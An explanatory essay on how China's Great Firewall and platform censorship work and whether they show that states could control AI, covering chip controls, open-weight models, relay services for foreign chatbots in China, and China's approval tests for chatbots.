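# China's Great Firewall as a precedent for state control of AI and information

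## How China's internet censorship came about and how it works

The Great Firewall is the equipment and rules that filter internet traffic crossing China's border. People also use the name loosely for Chinese internet censorship as a whole. Much of that censorship happens within China, where companies remove posts from their own platforms because the law holds them responsible for what appears there. The system covers more than a billion people. It now comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence, mostly because it largely works, although many well-informed people in the 1990s were sure that such a system would be impossible.

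John Gilmore, a programmer and a founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, said in 1993, "The Net interprets censorship as damage and routes around it." The claim had a basis in engineering. The internet breaks every message into packets, and the machines that forward them, called routers, send each packet along whichever path is open. If a cable is cut, the packets take another path. John Perry Barlow, another of the foundation's founders, extended the idea to politics in February 1996 with *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, which denied that governments had any sovereignty online or any means of enforcement worth fearing. President Bill Clinton expressed the same idea in March 2000 while arguing for China's entry into the World Trade Organization. He wished Beijing good luck in cracking down on the internet and compared the effort to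 trying to "nail Jell-O to the wall".

Gilmore's line holds for a network with many exits. China's has few.

### From the first gateways to the Cyberspace Administration

China got its first full internet connection in 1994. Two years later, before most Chinese people had ever been online, the State Council (China's cabinet) ordered that all international traffic use gateways provided by the telecommunications ministry. Police rules issued in December 1997 listed content that nobody was allowed to publish or pass on.

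Jessica Batke, an editor at the magazine ChinaFile, and Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, have pieced together much of the technical history of China's internet censorship from two decades of experiments. Their *Network-Level Censorship* reports that in the late 1990s dozens of independent internet providers kept their own lists of forbidden sites alongside the national ones. The state later centralised those lists and added new methods. In 2009, after violence in the western region of Xinjiang, the government cut the region off from the rest of the internet, including Chinese sites, for about ten months, Batke and Edelson recount in *Censorship*. It also blocked Facebook and Twitter that summer. By 2011 it had upgraded its filters to follow each cross-border connection closely. In 2014 Xi Jinping brought internet policy under a Communist Party group that he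 chaired, and the Cyberspace Administration of China became the main regulator.

Journalists have for years confused the Great Firewall with the Golden Shield, the Chinese police's nationwide information and surveillance project. The Ministry of Public Security began the Golden Shield in the late 1990s, largely to link police databases across the country. It keeps records on people, whereas the Great Firewall filters internet packets regardless of who sent them.

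Beijing defends its controls openly. A government white paper of June 2010, *The Internet in China*, declared that the internet within Chinese territory is under Chinese sovereignty. In December 2015 Xi told an international conference in Wuzhen that every country has the right to choose how to develop and regulate its own part of the network, a principle officials call cyber sovereignty. At home, the government justifies censorship as a way to protect social stability. It argues that rumours, fraud, pornography and calls for separatism do harm, and that a government that lets them spread is failing its people. Many other governments would agree with some of this, but China's rules are worded broadly. *The Locknet* (Batke and Edelson, 2025) quotes one that obliges platforms to close and report accounts that "stir up hot societal topics", which would cover most political argument in any country.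 It also finds that China's leaders regard censorship as essential to the Party's continued rule, and as more necessary when the economy slows.

### Blocking at the border

Network-level censorship filters traffic as it passes through cables and routers, mostly at the border, regardless of which app or site it belongs to. The Chinese government needs this filtering because it cannot order a newspaper in New York to delete an article. It does not publish how the filters work. Most of the technical knowledge comes from researchers abroad who send test packets into China and observe the responses. This method works because the filters mostly treat incoming and outgoing traffic alike.

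China's internet censorship starts with state ownership of the network. Five state-owned carriers handle domestic traffic and run the international gateways. According to a 2018 estimate that Batke and Edelson cite, two carriers controlled more than 90 percent of the paths into and out of the country. This makes the border a chokepoint, a place that most traffic must pass through and few parties run, so whoever controls it can control the traffic.

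The oldest method is IP blocking. Every website has a numerical IP address, and a router near the border requests a route to that address from the gateway. If the address is on a central blocklist, the gateway falsely reports that it is unreachable, so the router drops the packets and the user sees an error message. This costs almost nothing because it only requires changing entries in machines that the carriers already run. However, many small sites share one address, so blocking one of them also blocks the others.

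The second main method exploits the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, which turns a name such as nytimes.com into an IP address. Suppose a reader in Chengdu types in an American newspaper's domain name, which is on the DNS blocklist. The reader's computer requests the IP address from a nearby directory server, called a resolver. The resolver does not have it, so it sends a query to a server in the United States. Equipment at the border copies the query to a separate machine, called a middlebox, and lets the original continue unchanged. The middlebox finds the name on the blocklist and sends the resolver a forged reply containing a wrong address.

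The resolver now gets two replies and accepts the forged one because it comes from nearby and arrives first. If, for example, the middlebox is 15 milliseconds away from the resolver and the American server is 90, the forgery arrives after 30 milliseconds and the true answer after 180. The resolver ignores the true answer, stores the false address and gives it to the next person who looks up the same site. When researchers tested about 150,000 resolvers in China in 2014, more than 99.85 percent gave such polluted answers, according to Batke and Edelson.

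The firewall sends a forged reply instead of blocking the query because blocking takes a lot of computing power. A machine directly on the cable would have to inspect all traffic in real time without slowing it down. A machine that works from copies of the traffic only has to get its forged reply to the user before the real one arrives. It usually succeeds because it is closer to the user than the real server is, but sometimes the real reply arrives first.

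More middleboxes check the requests that get past both lists, looking deeper into the packets for banned site names and keywords. When a middlebox finds one, it sends both ends of the connection a forged "reset", a message that tells a computer to close the connection. Each computer does so because the message appears to come from the other. For about 90 seconds afterwards, the middlebox breaks any new attempt to connect, which can lead a user to conclude that the site is just unreliable.

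Encryption hindered China's censors for a while. In 2017 researchers found no filtering of HTTPS, the encrypted version of ordinary web traffic. By 2019 China had installed devices that read the site's name, the one useful field that HTTPS still left exposed. Engineers then found a way to encrypt the name too, and since mid-2020 China has blocked every connection that uses this method. Batke and Edelson regard this as a change of tactics, because the censors had previously let through traffic they could not read. Hardly anyone had adopted the new method, so blocking it did little economic damage.

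How much does all this block? A 2019 study found IP blocks on nearly 40,000 of the world's million most popular websites. For false DNS answers, researchers who tested 600 million domain names put the figure at about one million in the early 2020s, and a 2024 study counted nearly 1.1 million. Keyword filters caught more, about 2.4 million names a month in 2022 and 2023. The lists overlap in part, so the counts do not add up to a total. They do hint at where the censors aim: IP blocking alone hit nearly 4 percent of the most popular sites, while DNS blocking hit under 0.2 percent of all the names tested. (The methods and years differ, so this is only a hint.)

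The filtering has also become more precise. In 2020 the DNS filters still blocked tens of thousands of harmless sites whose names resembled forbidden ones, such as mentorproject.com, which contains "torproject.com". The censors had fixed this by 2024.

### Censorship inside the companies

Domestic messages, such as one from Guangzhou to Shanghai, do not pass through the Great Firewall in the strict sense. They are subject to service-level censorship, in which companies remove content from their own platforms. The state holds each company liable and leaves it to work out what to remove, so each firm keeps its own list of banned terms, based on its guess at what the authorities want. The tools that platforms everywhere already use to delete posts that break their advertising rules can also delete political posts.

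In January 2025, more than half a million Americans joined the app RedNote in two days to protest a planned US ban on TikTok. This created a compliance problem for RedNote, which was not equipped to check so many English-language posts. China's internet regulator reportedly told the company to keep the Americans' posts out of the feeds of users in China, and the company began recruiting English-speaking moderators.

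Censors can be quite precise about what they delete. Weibo, a large social network, lets people mention a visit to Tiananmen Square, but its moderators target discussions of the 1989 massacre there, especially those attracting attention. One analyst told Batke and Edelson that only 2 to 3 percent of the Weibo posts she monitors disappear. Those posts are not a representative sample, and the figure excludes posts that Weibo's software blocks before publication.

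Border blocking and company liability depend on each other. Blocking foreign platforms leaves the market to domestic ones, which the state can punish. App stores also keep out many foreign platforms. GreatFire, a group that tracks Chinese censorship, found that 66 of the 108 most downloaded apps worldwide were missing from Apple's store in China, and that none of the top ten was usable there. Since 2023, Chinese app stores may carry only apps that the industry ministry has approved. Users who give up on a blocked foreign service usually switch to a Chinese one that has a moderation team and a legal duty to report.

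The police and the courts back up the companies' censorship. Most users never deal with them, but persecuted groups can face severe penalties. Uyghurs in Xinjiang can be fined or detained just for having a banned app on their phones.

### A system that tolerates leaks

None of these parts works perfectly, and the people in charge seem content with that. Researchers have repeatedly found that 3 to 25 percent of the traffic the border filters should block gets through, even when nobody is trying to evade them. The equipment is a patchwork, probably from several manufacturers, and it gets overloaded at busy hours. When the censors began trying to block fully encrypted traffic, which looks like random noise, in November 2021, they used a few crude pattern-matching rules and no sophisticated AI.

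Batke and Edelson describe the result as censorship that is "good enough, enough of the time". Catching the last few percent of banned traffic would take far more expensive machines, and stricter rules would interfere with the foreign business traffic that China needs. Beijing even permits some virtual private networks (VPNs), which carry a user's traffic to blocked sites through an intermediary. Companies use the approved ones to reach foreign services, and the authorities can see where that traffic goes. Everyone else faces friction, meaning added expense, delay or trouble that deters most people without making access impossible.

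Fang Binxing, the computer scientist often called the father of the Great Firewall, has lately worked on the commercial side of censorship as chief scientist of the company Geedge Networks. Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* describes more than 500 gigabytes of files that leaked in September 2025 from Geedge and an allied research laboratory. The files show the company serving governments in Xinjiang, Jiangsu and Fujian, as well as customers abroad.

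Those files allow a rough estimate of how many people get past the blocks. Earlier guesses ranged from 3 to 30 percent of Chinese internet users, too wide a range to be of much use. Batke and Edelson (2026), in *Behind the Great Firewall*, analyzed Geedge's weekly traffic reports on two of Xinjiang's three big carriers for January to July 2023. Foreign traffic averaged just over 4 percent of all traffic crossing the region's borders, which they treat as an upper limit. For a lower limit, they use Google, the foreign service that drew the most connections, with about 48,000 separate IP addresses on an average day. They double that number to allow for the missing carrier, which gives roughly 100,000 people, or 0.4 percent of the region's population. They conclude that VPN users, approved and unapproved, make up a low single-digit percentage.

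Both bounds are uncertain. The 4 percent figure is a share of traffic, so the share of people could be higher if many of them each sent a little. The lower bound counts every address that contacted Google, but the same article argues that most of those connections carried too little data to load a page. People in Xinjiang also have more reason to be afraid than people anywhere else in China, so the rate elsewhere may be higher. Batke and Edelson note that even double or triple the Xinjiang rate would probably still be in single digits. That seems right, and it makes the old estimate of 30 percent look very unlikely.

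### The 2026 drive against individual users

The methods described so far act on traffic or on companies, but pressure on individual users grew during 2026. Chinascope's *Documents on China's Crackdown on Cross-Border Internet Access and VPN Use* (2026) describes a campaign that reportedly began in early April and involved several government departments. Universities, hospitals and government offices joined the campaign from September.

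Most of what outsiders know about the autumn comes through one X account, "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher", which publishes what people in China send in. China Digital Times, a US-based site that archives censored material, compiled the account's posts into a timeline of notices and purchases, *【立此存照】“使用即违法* (2026) (roughly, "For the record: to use it is to break the law"). The posts come with screenshots, many of them of public notices and tenders.

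The notices make no exceptions, even for study. The insurance school of the Central University of Finance and Economics warned students that a record of bypassing the blocks could count against them for scholarships, postgraduate places and civil-service jobs. It said that being unable to find a paper for their research was no excuse. The Communist Youth League in one Guangxi county declared it an offence to use software that bypasses the blocks, even to learn English or without looking at anything. A university in Gansu reportedly drew up a list of students who had bypassed the blocks on the campus network, recording their time on foreign social media to the second. In Zhejiang, a student who had no such software reported being called in for a talk after visiting the Australian and New Zealand immigration sites to apply for a visa.

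On 13 October a vocational college in Yiwu announced the winning bid for a system to audit cross-border internet traffic, at 170,000 yuan (about 25,000 US dollars). The specification required the system to look up cross-border browsing by account, build a profile of each person, and recognise visits to sites including the BBC, YouTube and China Digital Times. A health-data centre in Suzhou listed a "cross-border VPN monitoring device" among its purchases. China Digital Times' weekly digest *【CDT周报】第292期* (2026) also lists a gateway for a provincial hospital in Henan and a system for a county government's network. According to the digest, the team behind the X account searched the procurement notices of 2,952 colleges and found that 228, or about one in thirteen, had bought or renewed such monitoring within a year.

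The same digest reports that a college teacher in Xinjiang was detained by police and then lost their job for browsing foreign sites over a long period and reposting from them. It also reports that a student at Guangxi Medical University was put on probation for twelve months, but this seems to be an error. According to the site's own timeline, the university had only reposted an article from Chongqing that included the case.

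IANS's *Internet censorship deepens in China as universities tighten surveillance of students* (2026) relays a report by the Myanmar outlet Mizzima on similar notices at three institutions, including Central South University, which had students attend meetings on 23 October and sign a notice. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because IANS does not say where the notices came from, and they may come from the same posts. The evidence for the Yiwu purchase is the X account's post.

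There is first-hand evidence of such purchases from before the autumn, though. Guangxi International Business Vocational College, 广西国际商务职业技术学院 (2026), published a tender on 13 April for a system to monitor, trace and block "cross-border behaviour", with a budget of 1,779,000 yuan, more than ten times the Yiwu price. The system must match IP addresses to campus login accounts, so that staff can trace a connection to a named person. It must also rank the heaviest users in daily or weekly reports, alert staff when someone passes a threshold, and exempt anyone on an approved list. China Digital Times reads such tenders as a slow shift from blocking connections towards finding and catching people. This one fits that reading, because it combines packet filtering with records on people, which the Golden Shield was built to manage.

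According to the tender, the college wants automatic blocking because it will greatly reduce the risk of the authorities naming the college in a notice about network security. The college is protecting itself, as Weibo does when it deletes a post.

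## Does the Great Firewall show that states can control AI?

Opponents of AI restrictions often say that the technology is too useful and too easy to copy for any government to hold back. One reply is that people said much the same about the internet, and China held it back anyway. Set out in full, the reply has three premises:

1. Well-informed people said that no state could control the internet.
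2. China controlled it.
3. AI resembles the internet in the respects that made control work.

If all three are true, claims that AI is uncontrollable deserve less trust than they usually get. In April 2023, The Economist's *Welcome to ChatCCP* recalled Clinton's remark about Jell-O, judged that the Party had largely succeeded in creating an internet that serves its own purposes, and asked whether the same might happen with AI. China's internet regulator had just proposed rules for chatbots. The headline of *China’s strict new limits for generative A.I. chatbots* (Meyer, 2023) presented the rules as a chance to reconsider the six-month pause in AI development that an open letter had called for the month before.

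Others expected AI to undermine the Great Firewall. In March 2023 Fang Binxing, its chief designer, warned in an interview that tools like ChatGPT could trap people in an "information cocoon" and manipulate their views. The American economist Tyler Cowen took this as a sign that the censors were in trouble. His Marginal Revolution post *Yes, the Chinese Great Firewall will be collapsing* predicted that large language models, AI systems trained on text that can write and answer questions, would be so useful that Chinese people would seek out the best ones, which China would not be censoring. He added that good models might one day be trainable on a single chip and fit on a phone. Reason's *Maybe A.I. Will Be a Threat—To Governments* argued that censors can block one article and leave the rest of the internet alone, but a language model blends everything it has learned, so a country that lets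 the model in also lets in the forbidden material.

The premise about the 1990s is true but gives the argument little support, since one bad forecast shows only that such forecasts can be wrong. The argument depends on the other two premises.

### What China controlled

China has succeeded at control if that means few people see banned material, but not if it means none gets in, because its border filters leak. The success needs explaining, because for years getting past the blocks was cheap and the authorities rarely punished people for it.

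The best evidence comes from an experiment that Chen and Yang (2019) ran on university students in Beijing from 2015 to 2017 and reported in *The Impact of Media Censorship*. According to their 2018 draft, they recruited 1,807 students and set aside 331 who already had software for bypassing the blocks. They offered a random two-thirds of the remaining 1,476 a free 18-month subscription to such software, worth $25 a month, and logged the foreign sites the students visited. Some students also got four months of encouragement to read foreign news, first through newsletters about foreign outlets and later through quizzes that paid $2.50 for answers found on the front page of the New York Times' Chinese edition.

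Without the encouragement, only 55 percent of the students activated the software, whereas 86 percent activated subscriptions to a Chinese video service that the researchers gave away in the same way. Of those who kept using the software, fewer than 5 percent regularly read foreign news. With the quizzes, students who had activated the software raised their time on the New York Times' Chinese site to 5.6 minutes a week, and much of the increase lasted after the payments stopped. About 23 percent of the encouraged group paid to renew their access. They also knew more about censored events and thought less of the government. *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that their trust in the government fell by 21.3 percent.

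So most of these students had not been eager to get past the firewall. Chen and Yang think the students undervalued foreign news because they had never got used to reading it. In Chen and Yang's simple model, the censorship would survive if many more students got free access, but not if every student also got the encouragement. The sample was mostly from one elite university. Chen and Yang doubt that fear explained the low interest, since a few dollars overcame it. Fear would be harder to rule out today, because the study predates the 2026 pressure on individual users.

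The result fits political scientist Margaret Roberts's account of censorship as friction, which Chen and Yang draw on. Roberts argues that readers are impatient, so a slow connection or a small fee leads most of them to read something else, especially if they do not notice the censorship.

Friction works less well on things that people already use. On 29 September 2014, during mass protests in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked Instagram. William Hobbs and Roberts tracked posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. The number of daily users in their sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so about 53 percent kept using Instagram despite the block. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. New Twitter accounts in their sample jumped by more than 600 percent that day, although China had blocked Twitter for five years. Most of the new users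 followed entertainers and athletes, but within about a day some were discussing the Hong Kong protests, according to an interview about the study published by the Open Technology Fund, an American organisation that funds anti-censorship tools. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect, in which people learn to get past the blocks for something harmless and can then reach other blocked material.

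Hobbs and Roberts expect censorship to backfire mainly when a block is sudden and the blocked service is hard to replace. Twitter was already blocked on the mainland before the Instagram block, and they estimated that Hong Kong then had about 65 times as many daily Twitter users per internet user. China has controlled access well when people wanted something only mildly or could get it from a Chinese company, and much less well when they already valued it. Control was also easier because the state took charge of the internet gateways early, when people had little access to lose.

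### Can other states buy it?

The leaked Geedge files suggest that part of China's system is for sale. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) lists Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan among the customers. These customers still depend on Geedge, whose employees in China manage the systems remotely. Students at an allied laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences get data on internet users in those countries. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road*, buyers can also receive new features as software updates after Geedge has tested them inside China.

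Geedge sells network filtering. It cannot supply platforms like Weibo and RedNote, or the years Chinese companies had to grow while foreign competitors were blocked and the law required them to censor. A government that blocks Facebook without a local replacement takes away something its people use every day, and the Instagram case suggests that many of them will look for a VPN. The leak is good evidence that a state can buy the filtering equipment, but much weaker evidence that the equipment would give it the control China has.

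### Where AI differs

Suppose a block stops 99 percent of the people who try to read a banned article. If a million people try, 10,000 succeed. A censor can accept that, because the other 990,000 never see it.

Suppose a government bans a dangerous kind of AI system, 100 developers try to build one anyway, and the ban has an independent 99 percent chance of stopping each of them. The chance that it stops all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent. With five developers, that chance falls to about 5 percent.

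The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the risk depends on how many developers can try. To hold the risk from 100 developers down to 5 percent, the ban would need about a 99.95 percent chance of stopping each one, and nothing in the Great Firewall's record comes near that. Repeated attempts also raise the risk. If five developers each try once a year for ten years, they make 50 attempts, and the chance of at least one success rises to about 39 percent. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful because one developer's trick may help the others or alert the authorities.

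The harm done by a single evasion depends on the AI system. The Great Firewall is a fair guide when a government only wants to slow a technology's spread and can tolerate some leaks, but a poor one when a ban has to hold every time.

Advocates of AI controls usually rely on restricting advanced chips to keep the number of developers small. Chips are a chokepoint much like China's border gateways. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train the strongest models, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of those, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. But China could take over its gateways alone, whereas controlling the chip supply requires several governments to cooperate. The gateways also act on every packet that passes through them, while chip controls apply only when someone buys a chip, which then runs for years wherever it ends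 up. Chips are easier to control than information in one respect, because smugglers cannot copy them.

The chokepoint also weakens as computing gets cheaper. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. At that rate, even if an international ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, ordinary progress could cancel the increase in about a decade. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance, by half about every nine months according to an estimate the essay cites from computer vision. If that rate held for AI in general, the two trends together would cancel the increase in about two years. Both timelines extrapolate from periods without a ban, and a strict ban would presumably slow the trends.

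Open-weight models are even harder to control because their developers publish the trained parameters, which anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run. A government can block the site that hosts the files, but once enough people have copies, there is no central point left to block, and a model running on a local machine sends nothing across the border. Scarce chips would still limit how many copies could run at once, but any other control has to come before publication.

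Demand seems to be the most important difference. Beijing's censors had to keep students away from newspapers that few of them wanted to read, whereas a government restricting AI has to hold back companies and other governments that expect to get rich from it. The same essay compares this problem to that of tax havens, which survive because any country that undercuts the rest attracts their money, and argues that the reward for breaking an AI ban would be far larger.

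### Foreign AI models inside China

American AI models are a current test, because both China and the companies that make the models are trying to stop people in China from using them. OpenAI never launched ChatGPT in China and did not accept Chinese or Hong Kong phone numbers. In February 2023 Time reported that the Chinese government had banned services on WeChat, the country's main messaging app, that passed questions on to ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has gone further than OpenAI. In September 2025 it barred any firm more than half owned by companies based in unsupported countries such as China, wherever the firm operates. In April 2026 it began asking some users for a government identity document and a live selfie.

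None of this has stopped determined users from reaching foreign models. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes a grey market of relay services that pass Chinese customers' requests to these models. The services sell access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price, and their customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. The security firm Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning and later counted more than 80,000 (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China*).

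That number does not measure how much leaks through the Great Firewall. A server may have one customer or hundreds. Many customers also need a relay because of the American bans, or want one because it is cheap, and would still have those reasons if China removed its filters. On the other hand, the American checks must block some people who have already got past the firewall. The relays show only that two sets of controls, run by governments and companies with different aims, together leave a large gap.

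China has not tried very hard to close it. Qian judged in spring 2026 that the government was "not today especially motivated" to cut developers off from advanced American models. The Ministry of State Security did warn about relays on 8 June, and *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reported the ministry's concerns about leaked data and unauthorised transfers abroad. State television's version of the notice, 央视新闻's *警惕“AI中转站”数据安全风险 防范要点请牢记* (2026), is mild for a warning. It says relays are convenient, cheap and fill a gap in the market, and it acknowledges that people use them to get around limits on network access. It then advises users to choose authorised platforms and remove sensitive data first.

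Police have arrested at least one operator. China Newsweek's *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026) reports that a man in Shanghai, known online as "Guapi", announced in May that police had held him for 37 days for illegally obtaining access to models and then released him on bail. He expected a conviction. By August, the trade outlet behind 钛媒体's *AI中转站的生死一梦* was figuratively describing ordinary operators as queuing up for the police station.

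The Shanghai case seems to be about how the operator got his access rather than what his customers read. A lawyer told China Newsweek that defeating a foreign platform's security checks can count as a computer crime under Chinese law, so the police may in effect be protecting the American companies' systems. Another operator told the magazine that his suppliers had begun to require an internet business licence, which is only open to companies with at least a million yuan in registered capital. If this requirement spreads, a few licensed firms will replace many anonymous ones, and the state will have gatekeepers it can punish, as it does in social media.

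Cowen was right about the demand, as Chinese developers do go to some trouble to reach the best foreign models, but the firewall has not collapsed so far as he predicted. VPN users are probably still a small minority, and the authorities tightened controls during 2026. Chinese companies also built their own chatbots, which people can use without getting around the firewall and which the state can regulate. According to Jiang, developers still want the American models because they are better at coding. If these developers resemble Chen and Yang's students, few will go on to ask about Tiananmen, though the example of Instagram's users makes this less certain. Cowen's other condition, a top model that someone could train on a single chip, has not been met.

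The relays matter to AI policy more because they let capabilities leak than because they get around censorship. A developer can put large numbers of questions to a strong model and use the answers to train a cheaper one, which is called distillation. Qian notes that in February 2026 Anthropic reported a distillation campaign in which one network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. It is unverified whether relay operators routinely sell their customers' logs for distillation. Team Cymru could not inspect the requests it tracked, so it could not tell distillation from other heavy use. But when a rival can copy part of a model's ability just by having access to it, a leak of 1 percent can spread that ability much further than 1 percent of readers would spread a banned article.

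### Control without repression

Some people accept that states could control AI the way China controls the internet, but object to the measures this would require. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that better algorithms come mostly from small experiments and published ideas, so a government that wanted to stop them would have to police "what is ordinarily considered free speech". It concludes, with some hesitation, that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. A related objection is that uranium has few uses, while chips run much of the economy, and nobody knows how to identify the dangerous computations without inspecting the harmless ones too.

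The reply is that a government can restrict a few large developers without watching everyone else. China's system supports this up to a point. The state concentrated on gatekeepers, and Roberts wrote in 2018, in a passage that Chen and Yang quote, that an ordinary citizen faced "very few explicit constraints". A democracy could license and inspect the handful of companies that train the largest models without controlling what people read and write. It could publish the rules and let those companies challenge them in court. That would be closer to how governments treat drug makers or airlines than to the Great Firewall.

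This works as long as dangerous systems need data centres that only a few companies can afford. The essay suggests that it may eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10^24 computing operations, which cost roughly a million dollars in 2023. That estimate depends on a guess about how much computation the human brain does, and it may be far off. If it is roughly right, there would one day be thousands of possible developers instead of five, and a government that still wanted to enforce the ban would have to start monitoring individuals, as Chinese colleges began to do with their students.

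## Does the Great Firewall show that China will regulate AI tightly?

Some people also treat Chinese internet censorship as evidence of what China will do about AI at home. They reason that the Communist Party values political control more than economic growth, and that censorship shows it can impose that preference on a whole industry. Since a chatbot can tell anyone about anything, AI threatens the Party's control. They conclude that the Party will hold AI back, even if that slows economic growth.

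People have used this argument for different ends. After the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, a commenter on the forum LessWrong cited it as a reason to think China would accept a slowdown. Others expected China to fall behind unintentionally. Irene Zhang (2023), in *China's New AI Regulations*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, warned that censorship "may dramatically hinder the development and rollout" of Chinese language models and leave the country a step behind the West.

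Both uses fail to distinguish output control from development control. Output control means rules on what an AI system may say or show to the public. Development control means limits on which AI systems anyone may build, how capable they may be, or who may hold them. China has a great deal of output control and, so far, very little development control.

### Does the Party put control first?

Between 2020 and 2022, the Party acted as the argument predicts. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how regulators halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and destroyed much of a tutoring industry worth tens of billions. The government thought the country could withstand the damage because the economy was growing fast and Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition.

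Then ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and showed how far Chinese developers had fallen behind. China's growth dropped to 3.1 percent that year, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent the following June. Regulators became less strict. Singer and Sheehan see a cycle in which Beijing loosens control when it feels technologically weak and tightens it when it feels strong. They base this on only a few policy shifts, and the signals have conflicted since early 2025. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek restored Beijing's confidence in its technology, but the economy stayed weak.

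Strict AI regulation could also weaken the Party by slowing economic growth. Angela Zhang, a law professor, argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the Party draws its legitimacy from growth and nationalism as well as from social stability. The Chinese state also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, which gives it little reason to regulate them strictly. On this view, the Party will give up a lot of growth to suppress a direct political threat, but it does not generally prefer control to growth. The border filters are consistent with this, since they allow the foreign business traffic that China needs.

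### Rules on what AI may say

China's AI rules grew out of a dispute over news feeds. ByteDance's apps used algorithms to choose stories for each reader, which weakened the Party's control over what people read about, and in 2017 the Party turned against the company. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, traces the country's first major regulation on algorithms, issued in December 2021, to this dispute. The regulation required recommendation services to "actively transmit positive energy", which is too vague to enforce, and to adjust lists of trending topics by hand to suit government priorities.

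In Sheehan's account, the process of making such rules looks less top-down than the Great Firewall might suggest. Academics, journalists and companies all shape the ideas before ministries write them down. Reports on the dangerous working conditions of food-delivery riders led regulators to add protections for workers whose schedules are set by algorithms. Tencent, which owns WeChat, replaced the alarming word "deepfakes" with "deep synthesis", and the next regulation took that name. It required labels on synthetic images, audio and text that might mislead people. Regulators finished it on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out.

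The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, responded to ChatGPT with draft rules in April 2023. They required AI-generated content to embody "Core Socialist Values" and made companies responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data and their chatbots' answers. Nobody knew how to build a chatbot that met that standard. According to Irene Zhang, a company whose model broke the rules would have had three months to retrain it, and a company that refused to correct the model's faults risked suspension and a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about 14,600 US dollars at the time).

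Chinese scholars published objections, and Baidu, which had just shown its own chatbot, lobbied quietly. The final Interim Measures of July 2023 kept the requirement to uphold socialist values and the list of forbidden content. But they required companies only to take effective steps to improve their data and the accuracy of their answers, and they dropped the three-month deadline and the specific fines. They also exempted anyone who develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public in China, including laboratories that train models of any size.

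Singer and Sheehan point to the signatures as another sign of the change. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, signed second, ahead of the police ministry and several others. Angela Zhang goes further and argues that the measures give the public little protection and mainly signal to investors and officials that the state backs the industry. That seems right about privacy and job losses, but the rules are not just for show, since Zhang herself describes strict control of information alongside lenient treatment of nearly everything else.

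The state has kept adding rules on AI output. Since September 2025, services have had to put a visible label on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata.

China still has no general AI law, although Sheehan expected one in 2023. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported on 4 November that the planning agency had promised to speed up work on a comprehensive law. Two days later the national legislature passed laws including ones on cross-border corruption and Antarctic activities. The only AI measure reported in People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) was the ratification of an agreement setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI, but it mostly promises support for research and computing, along with better monitoring of risks.

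### Getting a chatbot approved

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first prove that the chatbot will handle political questions properly. A standards committee tied to the internet regulator spelled out the tests in February 2024, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document told companies to:

- sample their training data and reject any source in which more than 5 percent is illegal or harmful;
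- keep a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords;
- write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and get acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample;
- write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and get refusals to at least 95 percent of a sample;
- write at least 500 harmless questions on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, and get refusals to no more than 5 percent of a sample.

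A model can therefore pass while answering one in twenty of the questions it should refuse. The authorities tolerate some gaps in censorship here, as they do with the Firewall. The last test stops companies from simply refusing every question that mentions politics.

The company then files its self-assessment and details of its training data with the regulator, whose staff run their own checks. Angela Zhang wrote in 2024 that no other country required such an assessment before launch, and she regards it as, in effect, a licence.

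Approvals have become routine. The Cyberspace Administration of China approved 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, or about 20 a month in the second year. Its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) lists 133 more for September and October 2026, or about 66 a month, and a total of 1,245. Another 955 products use a model that the regulator has already approved, so they need only register with a local office. The approval tests have not kept the market small, but the totals leave out companies that failed or gave up, so they cannot show how hard the tests are.

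### How much Chinese models censor

The most often quoted figure is that DeepSeek's R1 model refuses 85 percent of sensitive questions. It comes from Promptfoo, an American company that makes software for testing AI systems. In January 2025, Promptfoo wrote 1,360 prompts about subjects the Party was likely to censor, such as Taiwanese independence and the Cultural Revolution, and R1 refused 1,156 of them. Promptfoo chose these subjects because it expected refusals, so the result does not mean that R1 refuses 85 percent of all political questions.

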